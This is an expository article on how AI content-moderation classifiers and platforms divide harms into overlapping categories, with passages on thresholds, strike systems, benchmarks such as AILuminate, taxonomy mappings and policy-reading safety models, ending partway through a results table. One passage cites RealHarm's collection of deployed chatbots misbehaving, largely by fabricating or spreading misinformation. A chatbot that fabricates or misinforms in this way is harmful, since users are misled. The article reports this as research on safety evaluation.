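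A developer could fix this by checking for violence first, but violence would then take precedence over every other category. Someone who described a suicide attempt might be told that the chatbot can't engage with violent content. Checking self-harm/intent before violence would avoid that.

### Choosing thresholds together

A false alarm in one category does no extra damage if another category has already flagged the same message. Loosening one threshold and tightening another can therefore improve the overall result, but a company will miss this if it sets each threshold separately.

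Son, Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, developed a way to set them all at once. Their program adjusts the thresholds to minimise:

loss = −recall + α × max(target precision − precision, 0)

The second term penalises any set of thresholds that misses the target precision, and α controls how heavily. They tried this on a Korean dataset with nine categories of hate speech, using a rule that removes a message if its score for any category passes that category's threshold. The table shows the best recall for each method.

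| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 95% precision | Recall at 97.5% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 for every category | 90.7% | Missed the target | Missed the target |
| Thresholds chosen one category at a time | 67.3% | 48.8% | 32.2% |
| Thresholds chosen together | 94.4% | 85.1% | 74.5% |
| Separate model trained for the policy | 90.7% | 86.9% | 78.6% |

Choosing the thresholds together worked almost as well as training a new model, and took only seconds. Son and colleagues appear to have tuned and tested the thresholds on the same data, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they are.

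They also tested the method on 23,596 items from the social app Azar that professional moderators had judged correctly. At 98.5% precision, recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds the company's experts had set. The team kept the actual recall confidential, so the number of extra violations caught is unknown.

The method measures only whether the final decision is right, whichever category led to it. That suits a company that removes all harmful content in the same way. If the company warns users for harassment and suspends them for hate, the program could loosen the hate threshold to catch more harassment, and some users would be suspended when they should have been warned. To prevent this, the company would need to include the penalties in the loss.

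More recent tests of combined detectors show a similar trade-off between missed harm and false alarms. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected 68 conversations in which a deployed chatbot had misbehaved and paired each with a corrected version. The APIs from OpenAI, Microsoft and Jigsaw caught between 10% and 50% of the bad conversations and raised few false alarms. LLM Guard, which combines several specialised detectors, caught more but also flagged more of the corrected versions.

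Better thresholds would fix only some of these misses. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation or fabrication, and none of OpenAI's 13 categories covers false statements as such.

### Images that no category checks

Coverage also depends on the type of input, because seven of OpenAI's 13 categories work only on text: the two for hate, the two for harassment, the two for illicit behaviour, and sexual/minors. If a developer submits an image without text, OpenAI says the API returns a score of 0 for these categories, so it can flag the image only under one of the other six.

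If a user types "People of your religion deserve a beating", the hate category covers it. If he posts a picture of the same words, only the categories for violence, self-harm and sexual content apply, and probably none of them fits because the picture shows no beating. The developer could extract the words with text recognition software and submit them as text, but that wouldn't help with a racist cartoon without words.

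When a category doesn't support images, a score of 0 is easy to misread as a sign that the API checked the image and found nothing. In OpenAI's sample output for an image, the unsupported categories don't score exactly 0, and harassment, for example, scores about 0.001. A separate field reliably shows whether a category was checked by listing the types of input each score applies to, and for harassment that list is empty. Software that stores only the scores would lose this information.

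A company that relied on the general sexual category might treat a sexual image of a child as ordinary nudity, because the category accepts images but doesn't indicate that the person shown is a child. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to its general moderation model, and offers approved organisations a separate image classifier. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* also recommends software that compares images with digital fingerprints of known abuse material.

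Content can also get through because of timing or a technical failure. If a developer streams a chatbot's response as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only once the response is complete, when the user may already have read it. If moderation fails, the API may return an error instead of scores, and a program that treats a missing flag as "safe" would let the content through.

### One message, one strike or two?

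Many platforms give users strikes for violations and increase the penalty as the strikes add up. If a company counted every flagged category as a strike, a message flagged as both hate and harassment would earn its author two strikes. Someone who sent two such messages would have as many strikes as someone who sent four insults flagged only as harassment.

Meta ties strikes to removed content, so a post that breaks two rules should receive only one strike. According to Meta's *Counting strikes*, the company may apply a strike when it removes a post, and may count several posts that it removes at once as a single strike.

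On Xbox, Microsoft's gaming network, the number of strikes a player receives depends on the category of the violation. Video Games Chronicle's *Xbox has launched a new strike-based enforcement system for online conduct* lists one strike for profanity, two for harassment and three for hate speech. Strikes last six months, and a player who reaches eight loses access to social features, such as messaging and multiplayer, for a year (Xbox, 2023).

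Xbox's *Community standards* discuss harassment and hate under the same heading, and don't say which applies when a message is both. A homophobic slur sent to another player is an obvious example. At the 2023 rates, the choice would affect how quickly a player who kept sending such messages lost access for a year:

| Counting rule | Strikes per message | Messages needed to reach eight strikes |
|---|---|---|
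| Harassment only | 2 | 4 |
| Hate speech only | 3 | 3 |
| Both, added together | 5 | 2 |

Xbox probably doesn't add the strikes together, since it attaches strikes to each enforcement and one message would normally lead to one enforcement. Even so, the penalty for a first offence would differ, because two strikes bring a one-day suspension while hate speech brings three days, according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft's new online rules give cheaters and trolls 7 second chances*.

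YouTube's penalties depend partly on whether a user breaks the same policy again. A first violation usually brings a warning, which expires after 90 days if the user completes a short training session on the policy. YouTube says that another violation of the same policy within those 90 days may bring a strike, while a violation of a different policy brings another warning. Suppose a user completes the training after a harassment warning, then uploads a video insulting someone's religion within the 90 days. The user may get a strike and lose the right to upload for a week if the reviewer labels the video harassment, but will get a second warning if the reviewer labels it hate.

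De Bailliencourt (2023) explains in *Supporting creators with an updated account enforcement system* that TikTok permanently bans an account that reaches the limit of strikes under one policy or for one feature, such as comments. The limit may be lower for hateful ideologies than for spam. Splitting one policy into two would give some users more chances, because each new policy would have its own count. TikTok limits this effect by also banning accounts that collect many strikes across all policies.

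In some categories, one violation is enough for a ban. TikTok bans users the first time they promote or threaten violence. The sender of the message about deserving a beating would get one strike if TikTok treated it as bullying, but would lose the account if TikTok treated it as promoting violence.

Meta's penalties depend partly on which policy a post violates. According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, penalties on Facebook usually start with a warning and reach a one-day posting ban at the seventh strike and a 30-day ban at the tenth. Under more severe policies, such as the one on dangerous organisations, users can lose features like live video from the first strike. Meta also ignores most violations in posts more than 90 days old, but can go back four years for severe ones. A six-month-old post praising an armed group's attack on a mosque might therefore earn a strike if Meta classifies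 it as support for a dangerous organisation, but not if Meta classifies it as hate.

Meta also lets users remove a first strike by taking a training course. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this option is not available for more serious violations, such as sexual exploitation. When a post fits both a mild and a severe category, Meta usually records the severe one, so overlap will tend to lead to harsher treatment.

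### Reasons and appeals

The category is often the main explanation a user gets. YouTube tells users what it removed, which policies they violated, how this affects their channel and what they can do next. A user given the wrong category may take training on a rule they didn't break and argue against the wrong charge. For instance, someone accused of hate might point out that the insult had nothing to do with a protected group, and a reviewer could agree but still keep the video down as harassment.

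The platforms' published rules don't cover what happens to the penalty when an appeal changes only the category, although moving a message from hate speech to harassment on Xbox should remove one strike and shorten a first suspension by two days. Meta restores a post and removes the strike if it finds that the post followed its standards. Xbox removes a strike if it reverses the enforcement, and allows appeals only against "eligible" enforcements.

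Companies that use someone else's classifier can explain a flag only with what the classifier reports. OpenAI's API returns categories and scores but not the words or the part of a definition that led to the flag. Some guard models, such as WildGuard, return no category, so a company using one would need another model or a human reviewer to find out which rule the user broke.

### Bans and reports to the authorities

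Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) brings some of the most severe consequences. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company immediately bans accounts that upload or request it and reports them to NCMEC. OpenAI also bans users who try to get a chatbot to write stories that sexualise children, and reports them if apparent CSAM is involved. How OpenAI classifies a case therefore helps determine whether it reports the user outside the company.

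EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026) describes a more gradual approach, with warnings, temporary suspensions, and permanent removal for repeated violations. OpenAI may have changed its policy since 2025, or it may treat people who search for CSAM differently from people who upload it.

In July 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts when a teenager violated its policies on violence. A threat against a classmate could count as violence or harassment, and which category is applied might determine whether the parents are notified.

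There is little direct evidence that such choices have decided real cases. This section's examples about strikes, appeals and notifications are inferred from published rules, which reviewers may apply differently in practice.

The outcome of the best-documented recent case depended on a threshold instead. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account after detecting activity related to gun violence, but didn't tell the police. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Korean legal column *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026) summarises the dispute in the lawsuits that followed. OpenAI maintains that the conversations justified a ban but didn't meet its higher internal standard for telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that the safety team recommended telling the police and that management decided only to ban the account. OpenAI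 denies that particular executives were involved in the decision.

Both sides accept that OpenAI had recognised the subject as gun violence, so a clearer boundary between categories would probably not have changed the outcome. The outcome depended on how specific and imminent a threat had to be before OpenAI contacted the police, a threshold that can't be read from a category name.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026). With no earlier figure given for comparison, the total doesn't show whether the company now reports cases it would previously have handled with a ban alone.

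## Can a shared taxonomy or a formal mapping fix the boundaries?

Many of the problems described so far arise because each company draws its own category boundaries, so an obvious fix is for every company to use the same ones. Companies could also keep their own categories and publish a precise mapping from these to other schemes. Or annotators could record the features of a message separately, such as whom it attacks and how severely, instead of choosing a category.

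### From one category to "any of them"

MLCommons, the industry consortium whose categories Meta adopted for Llama Guard, has tried to create a shared list. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, created as part of a safety test for chatbots. The taxonomy has 13 hazard categories, but the test covers only seven. The team reviewed more than 25 taxonomies, interviewed 12 experts from civil society and spent ten weeks refining the list. They compared it with 17 other taxonomies and found similar categories. But they still wrote new test prompts, partly because existing datasets defined those categories in importantly different ways.

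Vidgen and colleagues wanted mutually exclusive categories, and wrote precedence rules for likely conflicts:

| Content | Category in version 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Violence against oneself | Suicide & Self-Harm |
| A violent sex crime against an adult | Sex-Related Crimes |
| A sex crime against someone under 18 | Child Sexual Exploitation |
| Physical abuse of a child | Violent Crimes |
| Help with making a chemical weapon | Indiscriminate Weapons |
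| Encouragement to use a chemical weapon | Violent Crimes |

These rules settle many cases that OpenAI's and Microsoft's definitions leave open. Hate was harder to separate from Violent Crimes because both included mass violence and murder. Vidgen and colleagues wrote each prompt to fit exactly one category, but they acknowledge that some, such as violent hate speech, could fit two.

Exclusive categories also made the test less realistic. Much of the concern about weapons of mass destruction involves terrorism, but a prompt about a terrorist making nerve gas would have fitted two categories, so the team left terrorism out of its weapons prompts.

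MLCommons changed its approach in version 1.0 of the benchmark, AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines 12 hazards, with elections now part of Specialized Advice. Each prompt still belongs to one hazard, but a chatbot's response may violate several. Annotators decide "merely whether it is unacceptable under any of them" and don't have to say which ones.

This rule avoids many arguments, because the definitions still overlap:

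- Violent Crimes includes hate-motivated violence, and Nonviolent Crimes includes other hate-motivated crimes. Both can overlap with Hate.
- Nonviolent Crimes includes threats. A response that helps someone threaten to break a neighbour's arm fits there, but it may also encourage assault, which is a violent crime.
- Privacy covers login credentials, and Nonviolent Crimes covers hacking. A response that gives a user someone else's password could fit both.
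- Sex-Related Crimes includes sharing intimate images without consent. If the response also reveals where the person lives, it fits Privacy too.

Suppose a chatbot writes "People of your religion deserve a beating." One annotator might see this as endorsing assault and another as demeaning people for their religion. Under the AILuminate rule, both mark the response unacceptable, and MLCommons never learns that their reasons differed.

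### What a grade for one hazard measures

AILuminate's official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. MLCommons gives each chatbot an overall grade and a grade for each hazard. The overall grade depends on the share of all responses that are unsafe. Each response counts once, so overlapping hazards can't inflate that share.

The grade for a single hazard is easier to misread. MLCommons calculates it from the prompts it assigned to that hazard:

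score for hazard h = unsafe responses to prompts about h / all responses to prompts about h

An unsafe response counts against a chatbot's grade for the prompt's category, whatever kind of harm the response contains. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a defamation prompt that leads a chatbot to help with a nonviolent crime without defaming anyone. The response counts against the chatbot's defamation grade but not its grade for nonviolent crimes. Similarly, a defamatory response to a prompt about hate doesn't affect the defamation grade.

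Counting every unsafe response under the prompt's category, even if it contains a different harm, can change a chatbot's grade. MLCommons divides the chatbot's percentage of unsafe responses by that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair". Suppose a chatbot gives 16 unsafe responses to the 1,000 defamation prompts, or 1.6%, and six of them contain no defamation. If the reference system's score is 1.0%, the ratio is 1.6 and the grade is "Fair". Counting only the ten defamatory responses would give a ratio of 1.0 and a grade of "Good", provided that all the reference system's unsafe responses were defamatory.

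The defamation grade therefore measures how well a chatbot handles requests for defamation. The grade is useful to a developer who wants to know which requests get past the chatbot's safeguards, but it is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot defames people.

MLCommons may address this in a future version by identifying the hazard in each response. The existing human labels won't help, because annotators recorded only whether a response violated the standard. Annotators would have to relabel the responses by hazard and deal with the overlaps that the current rule lets them ignore.

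### How adopters change the list

A common list makes results comparable only if its users don't change it. But MLCommons calls Sexual Content and Specialized Advice "contextual" hazards, and lets organisations leave them out of a test where they don't apply. An erotic fiction service, for example, could drop Sexual Content and keep Child Sexual Exploitation.

Adopters have gone further. Meta added a category for attacks through an AI system's coding tool, and Abdelnasser and colleagues put 42% of their Arabic prompts in "Other". Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, merged the 12 hazards into seven categories for a small classifier that runs on ordinary computers:

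| Category in the classifier | AILuminate hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | Violent Crimes; Indiscriminate Weapons |
| Hate and defamation | Hate; Defamation |
| Sexual content | Sexual Content; Sex-Related Crimes; Child Sexual Exploitation |
| Self-harm | Suicide and Self-Harm |
| Sensitive information | Privacy; Intellectual Property; also leaks of confidential company information |
| Harmful advice | Specialized Advice; also other harm in the form of advice |
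| Illicit acts | Nonviolent Crimes |

Hazards were merged if they had too few training examples or seemed to need similar detection skills. These are good reasons when building a classifier, but they have little to do with which hazards overlap. Hate is now grouped with Defamation, even though it overlaps much more with Violent Crimes, which also covers hate-motivated violence and remains in a different category.

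To compare the classifier with AILuminate, da Cruz Filho and colleagues expand each category back into its original hazards. They call this step "lossy but consistent". For example, a flag for a racist insult becomes a flag for both Hate and Defamation. A flag for a leaked business plan becomes one for both Privacy and Intellectual Property, though company leaks were added to the MLCommons list and may fit neither hazard.

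The merged sexual category also prevents the erotic fiction service from turning off checks for sexual content while keeping those for child sexual exploitation, an option MLCommons had left open. The category code alone can't separate the two, but severity ratings could help, because the developers intend child abuse material always to receive the maximum severity.

Adopters can also differ about what the standard contains. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues leave out elections, which they describe as a possible 13th hazard beyond version 1.0. But version 1.0 already includes electoral advice under Specialized Advice, a category their classifier is supposed to cover in full.

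They chose the MLCommons list partly so that others could compare results with theirs, but a standard helps only with systems whose developers have adopted it. They couldn't directly compare their classifier with ShieldGemma, WildGuard or IBM's Granite Guardian, because those models use other taxonomies.

Some teams have good reasons not to adopt a shared taxonomy. *BELLS-O* rejected existing taxonomies because some had more than 50 categories and others left out too much. Some had several categories for cyberattacks but put assault, drug offences and harassment together in one. That imbalance matters in a test that gives every category the same number of prompts, because cyberattacks would make up a large share of the total. It may matter much less to a company that uses the categories to send reports to specialist reviewers.

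### What a mapping preserves

If companies keep different categories, someone has to map one scheme to another. The crosswalks that auditors build for a single comparison often list only which category goes with which. A formal mapping also records how the two categories are related. If A and B are the sets of content that two categories cover, there are four useful relations:

| Relation of A to B | In sets | Example |
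|---|---|---|
| Exact | A = B | Nonviolent Crimes in AILuminate and Illicit acts in the small classifier, as its developers intend |
| Narrower | A lies wholly inside B | Hate in AILuminate and Hate and defamation in the classifier |
| Broader | B lies wholly inside A | Hate and defamation in the classifier and Hate in AILuminate |
| Partial | A and B share some content, and each has content of its own | OpenAI's violence and Meta's Violent Crimes |

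In the last example, a vivid description of a murder that urges readers to copy it fits both OpenAI's category and Meta's. A scene from a war film fits only OpenAI's, and instructions for kidnapping someone without hurting them fit only Meta's.

The relation between two categories determines what a count in one shows about the other. Suppose two companies label the same 10,000 messages perfectly, and one reports 300 in its category A. If the other company's category B is exactly the same as A, B also contains 300 messages. If A is narrower than B, B contains at least 300, and if A is broader, B contains at most 300. If the match is only partial, the count shows very little about B, which could contain fewer messages or many more.

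Chaining mappings can lose even this information. Some chains are safe, since if A is narrower than B and B is narrower than C, then A must be narrower than C. But a chain from Hate to Defamation through the broader category "Hate and defamation" shows only that both fall within that category, not that they overlap.

Partial matches between categories can mislead when they are chained together. NVIDIA's Guns/Illegal Weapons category partly matches Microsoft's Violence category, which includes descriptions of weapons. The Violence category also lists bullying, so it partly matches OpenAI's harassment category. Someone who followed the chain without checking the definitions would match questions about illegal rifles to insults about a colleague.

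Knowing how much category A overlaps with B, and B with C, isn't enough to work out how much A overlaps with C. Suppose each category contains 100 messages, with 40 in both A and B, and 50 in both B and C. The number in both A and C could be anything from 0 to 90, so multiplying the two shares to get 20 is unreliable. The overlap would be 0 if the 40 and the 50 were different messages and A and C shared none outside B. It would be 90 if the 50 included all of the 40 and A and C shared another 50 messages outside B.

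Mapping every pair of schemes directly is the safest approach, but the work grows quickly, and ten schemes already need 45 mappings. Mapping each scheme to a common framework takes only ten, but every comparison between two schemes then depends on two mappings instead of one.

### Ten schemes in six categories

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) used this kind of framework to check which harms AI safety datasets cover in Hausa, Swahili and French. The researchers audited 20 datasets and found at least ten labelling schemes that weren't equivalent. Some labelled posts only as offensive or not, one scored eight kinds of toxicity, and another had a hierarchy of 12 hazards. The researchers mapped them all to six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation.

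The mapping used three rules for difficult labels. It compared definitions instead of names. If a label covered two of the six categories, it recorded the label under both and flagged the split. If a label fitted none, it recorded the label as outside the framework instead of forcing it into the nearest category. It also kept the original labels, so anyone who disagreed could redo the mapping.

One Hausa dataset has a single "offensive" label that combines hate speech and harassment. Onuoha and colleagues recorded the dataset under both categories. This makes sense in a study of coverage, since the dataset contains examples of each, but it would be a bad way to count posts in each category, because every offensive post would count as both hate speech and harassment.

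Some of the mappings are debatable. The researchers define harassment as abusive conduct directed at an individual, but they map Jigsaw's "obscene" label to it, even though a comment can be obscene without being directed at anyone. Under their own rule for labels that span a boundary, at least part of "obscene" seems to belong outside the framework.

Their most striking result is that neither Hausa nor Swahili had any safety data on self-harm or sexual content originally written in that language. The self-harm finding depends little on the mapping, because the harms labelled in the original Hausa and Swahili data were mainly hate, offensive speech, incitement and political misinformation, none of which is easy to confuse with self-harm. A claim that one language had twice as much harassment data as another would be much less reliable.

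The framework's six categories also leave gaps. A Swahili test of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak private information falls outside all six. A set of Hausa prompts about violence against individuals doesn't fit the extremism category, which requires ideological or communal violence. The researchers describe these cases separately, so readers can see tests that a table of only the six categories would have left out.

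### Mappings that software can read

Companies that need many mappings can store them in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that IBM built for AI risks. The Atlas groups risks by whether they arise in a system's inputs, in its use, in its outputs or outside the technology. A set of open-source tools called Risk Atlas Nexus links these risks to other taxonomies, including those of the US standards agency NIST and the security organisation OWASP.

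IBM stores the mappings in a published format, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings, which other organisations' software can read. A company that has already sorted its tests by NIST's risks can use the graph to find related entries in IBM's list without sorting the tests again. It can also add its own taxonomy and mappings, or look up software and procedures for reducing a risk.

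IBM's entry for "hallucination", the term for false or unfounded statements by an AI model, shows why a link needs a label. It lists two related risks, "Confabulation" from NIST and "Overreliance" from OWASP. Judging by the names, confabulation is much the same as hallucination. Overreliance is a person's excessive trust in a system. It makes hallucinations more dangerous but is a different problem, and IBM's own list has a separate risk for it. A program that treated both links as matches would equate NIST's confabulation with OWASP's overreliance.

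The Atlas is also too coarse for most content moderation. Its "Spreading toxicity" risk covers the deliberate use of a model to produce hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content. OpenAI would divide most of that content among hate, harassment and sexual content. A link from each OpenAI category to "Spreading toxicity" could be accurate without helping anyone decide where hate ends and harassment begins. Bagehorn and colleagues report no test of whether two people would independently create the same links.

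An ontology adds stricter definitions of the kinds of things in a graph and the relations allowed between them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) presents two ontologies for companies that must document risks under the EU's AI Act. The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) has 56 general classes, such as "Risk Source" and "Impact". The Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds more specific ones, for a total of 402.

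AIRO separates the source of a risk, its direct consequence, and the eventual impact on people. In one example, Golpayegani and colleagues model Uber's use of facial recognition to check drivers' identities. Some drivers from ethnic minorities lost their work when the system failed to recognise them. By AIRO's definitions, the failed check would be a consequence and the loss of work an impact. Harm taxonomies often combine such stages. "Violence", for instance, can refer to a description of an attack, encouragement to carry one out, or the resulting injury.

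A moderation team couldn't simply label messages with VAIR, which was designed for describing AI systems to regulators. It has 118 classes for the purposes of AI systems and 44 for sources of risk, but only four for consequences and five for impacts. Those counts give no reason to think it could separate a threat from an insult.

Formal definitions don't remove overlaps either. In an ontology, developers can declare two classes "disjoint", meaning that nothing may belong to both, and software can then detect any item assigned to both. An automated checker warned Golpayegani and colleagues that they hadn't declared some classes disjoint, but they made no change because the classes could share members. That was probably the right decision. Declaring hate and violence disjoint, for example, would make software report an error for any message that was both, but it wouldn't remove the overlap.

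The source documents sometimes defined the same term differently. In the international risk standard that the team used, a risk can have good effects, while the AI Act's definition covers only harm, so the team wrote a new definition for AIRO. This gives AIRO's users one meaning, but anyone who also works with the law and the standard now has three definitions to distinguish.

The team's experience suggests how to make a taxonomy easier to maintain. While the AI Act was going through the legislature, its general concepts stayed largely the same but the specific ones kept changing, so the team moved the specific classes into VAIR and kept AIRO small. Others have reused AIRO more often than VAIR. Of the 63 works citing the AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology, including IBM's work on Risk Atlas Nexus, compared with eight of 58 for VAIR. Meta could have avoided some trouble with a similar arrangement,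 in which new categories never changed the codes of old ones.

### Recording features separately

A mapping has to work with the categories people have already chosen. A faceted scheme avoids some of the conflicts between categories by splitting the classification of each message into several narrower questions. Vidgen and colleagues considered this for later versions of the MLCommons benchmark. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) builds such a scheme from 119 labels in 18 datasets of online abuse.

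The datasets used the same labels for different things. In one, "hate speech" covered only abuse that was threatening or incited violence, while insults and discrimination counted as "offensive language". In others, "hate speech" covered all of these. The label mainly described how severe the abuse was in the first dataset, but often described whom the abuse was about in the others. A single list of categories can use only one of these meanings, whereas a faceted scheme can record both severity and target.

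Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues record five features of an abusive message:

- Context: whether it is an original post or a reaction to another one.
- Target: whether it attacks an individual or a group.
- Intensity: whether it threatens or glorifies violence, or is verbal abuse. Verbal abuse is further divided into dehumanisation, derogation (such as stereotypes) and animosity (such as hostile accusations).
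- Directness: whether the abuse is explicit or implicit.
- Theme: what the abuse is about, with separate questions for 12 themes, including religion, race, gender and age.

Annotators choose one answer at each level of a question but can freely combine answers to different questions. Abuse of East Asian women, for example, can have both race and gender as themes. The scheme has no separate feature for the act, such as threatening or insulting someone, and a threat is a level of intensity.

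The table applies the scheme to a clear threat and to the message from the woman's colleague, assuming that each is an original post:

| Feature | "We are coming to beat up the Muslims at your mosque." | "People of your religion deserve a beating." |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Group | Group, or the woman herself |
| Intensity | Threatening | Threatening or glorification |
| Directness | Explicit | Explicit |
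| Religion | Muslims | Unspecified |
| The other 11 themes | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The threat no longer raises the question of whether it is "really" hate or violence. The record shows that it threatens a group because of religion. A company could use the same record to work out several of the categories in commercial schemes:

| Category | Rough rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's hate | Any abuse whose theme is on OpenAI's list of characteristics |
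| OpenAI's hate/threatening | The same, if the intensity is "threatening" |
| Perspective's identity attack | Any abuse with an identity as its theme |
| Perspective's threat | "Threatening", whatever the theme |

If one company counts abuse about age as hate and another counts it as harassment, each can apply its own rule to the same labels. An auditor could also recalculate one company's figures using the other's rule, which isn't possible if the content is labeled only "hate".

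The colleague's message is harder to classify. It refers to a group, but "your" also makes it an attack on the woman, and the annotator must choose between the two. Its intensity is also unclear. Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues give "You deserve to be exterminated" as an example of threatening language, which suggests that "deserve a beating" is threatening too. But they define glorification to include praise for violence and incitement, and the message approves of a beating without saying that anyone will carry it out. If they counted it as threatening, the rule for Perspective's threat category would also give the wrong result, because Perspective requires an intention to cause harm.

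Facets divide one disagreement into smaller ones. Two annotators who argue over whether a message is "hate" or "violence" might agree that it is explicit and about religion, and disagree only about its intensity. That disagreement is easier to fix, since one more example in the guidelines could settle it.

The scheme covers much less than most commercial taxonomies, with nothing for self-harm, weapons or fraud. It excludes attacks on ideas, so annotators would have to decide whether a harsh remark about a religion also attacks its followers. Its themes don't include caste, which is on OpenAI's list, or pregnancy, which NVIDIA includes. Adding themes to a faceted scheme is fairly easy because the existing ones can stay as they are, but someone would still have to check old messages against each new theme.

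Hosseini Moghaddam and colleagues report that their scheme covered 99% of the labels in the 18 datasets, and that 85% of its classes never received more than one label from the same dataset. But they designed the scheme around these datasets and split compound labels into parts before mapping them, so a good fit was likely. They left user studies for later, so there is no evidence yet that annotators apply the scheme's facets more consistently than ordinary categories.

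### Cost, law and purpose

A faceted scheme asks annotators several questions about each message, which gives them more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree 90% of the time on each of four independent questions, they give the same four answers for only 66% of messages. This isn't necessarily worse than 80% agreement on a single category, because three matching answers out of four are still useful. But the scheme would look unreliable if a company reported only how often annotators agree on all four.

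The extra work may be modest if annotators answer the detailed questions only for abusive posts. A platform already records whether a post is a reply, which leaves 15 questions: target, intensity, directness and the 12 themes. A random sample of 1,000 posts with 30 abusive ones would then need 1,000 initial decisions and 450 further answers, an increase of 45%. Answering every question for every post would add 15,000 answers instead of 450. Annotators would have much more extra work in a dataset where most items are abusive.

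Differences between countries' laws are a harder problem for any shared list. MLCommons describes its physical and nonphysical hazards as a minimum for all regions, and expects some companies to be stricter. But it wrote version 1.0 in line with American cultural norms and without a public comment period. Its definition of Hate protects "sensitive, personal characteristics" without listing them, so people in Singapore and Canada could apply the same definition and protect different groups.

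Facets could help here because a company can record that a message concerns sexual orientation before anyone decides whether local law protects it. They won't settle legality by themselves, because a law may depend on the speaker's intention or on whether the statement was public, and this scheme records neither. The EU's experience suggests that a common list doesn't guarantee consistent reporting, since platforms' totals often disagreed even when they used the same categories.

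Companies also have good reasons to sort content differently. A team that handles emergencies needs to separate people at risk of suicide from people encouraging it. A team training a small classifier may have to merge categories because it has too few examples. Using the same labels for both would make at least one team worse at its job.

Companies could keep their own categories for everyday decisions and use shared facets only for the figures they publish. Each company's annotators would record the facets for a random sample of posts, and the company would publish the total for each combination, such as threats about religion. Readers could then add up the combinations that fit their own definition of hate, without guessing which ones the company had included.

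## Can models that read the policy do without fixed categories?

Most of the classifiers described so far learn their categories during training. A company that disagrees with where the vendor drew a line has to map the vendor's categories to its own or train another model. With a policy-reading model such as CourtGuard, the company writes its own rules in ordinary language. The model receives those rules with each message and judges the message against them.

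OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from labelled examples. A policy-reading model takes the policy as input along with the message, so an operator that wants abuse about age to count as hate can add "age" to its list of protected characteristics, without new labels or retraining. The operator can also write rules that no vendor offers, such as one for posts about cheating in a video game.

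### How CoPE learns to follow the text

A language model has already learned what people usually call hate speech, so it may ignore a policy that defines the term differently. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to prevent this by pairing the same message with several policies that give it opposite labels. For instance, a joke about old people and computers would be a violation under a policy that protects age and acceptable under one that doesn't. A model that relied on its general idea of hate would get one of the two wrong.

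The method needs policies that give one clear answer for nearly every message. To find unclear wording, the team had an AI model rephrase each policy without changing its meaning. SafetyKit, a moderation tool built on GPT-4, then labelled the same messages under both versions. The team read the messages whose labels differed, corrected the labels and revised the policy. They repeated this process until the F1 score between the two sets of labels passed 0.9.

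This check can miss an ambiguity if the tool always resolves it the same way. For example, if a policy defines harassment as abuse of "any target", GPT-4 might count religious groups as targets under both wordings, while human readers still disagree about whether they count.

The team then wrote stricter and more lenient versions of each policy and, for some harms, versions with slightly different definitions. They used the results to train a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which is small enough to run on one graphics card and answers only whether a message violates the policy. The table shows F1 scores, as percentages, on messages and policy variants the team kept out of training. Ethos is an outside dataset, and a dash means the team published no score because the harm falls outside the model's own categories.

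| Harm | CoPE | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91 | 87 | 74 | 80 |
| Hate speech (Ethos) | 84 | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Toxicity | 90 | 75 | – | – |
| Sexual content | 89 | 82 | 60 | 85 |
| Self-harm | 88 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 | – | 52 |

CoPE's lead on hate speech almost disappears on Ethos. CoPE probably had an advantage on the team's own test policies, which came from the same process as its training policies. It scores lowest on harassment, which is also the category that annotators of the Arabic prompts agreed on least. Chakrabarti and colleagues can't tell whether the low score is due to inconsistent data or the difficulty of the category.

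Because CoPE checks one policy at a time, an operator with 13 categories has to run it 13 times per message. As in any multi-label scheme, the same message can still be counted under both hate and violence.

### What OpenAI reports for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. Unlike CoPE, it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Safety Reasoner is OpenAI's internal tool of the same kind, and gpt-oss-120b is the general model OpenAI used to make the larger safeguard model.

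| Model | Correct under every policy | F1 on OpenAI's 2022 test | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
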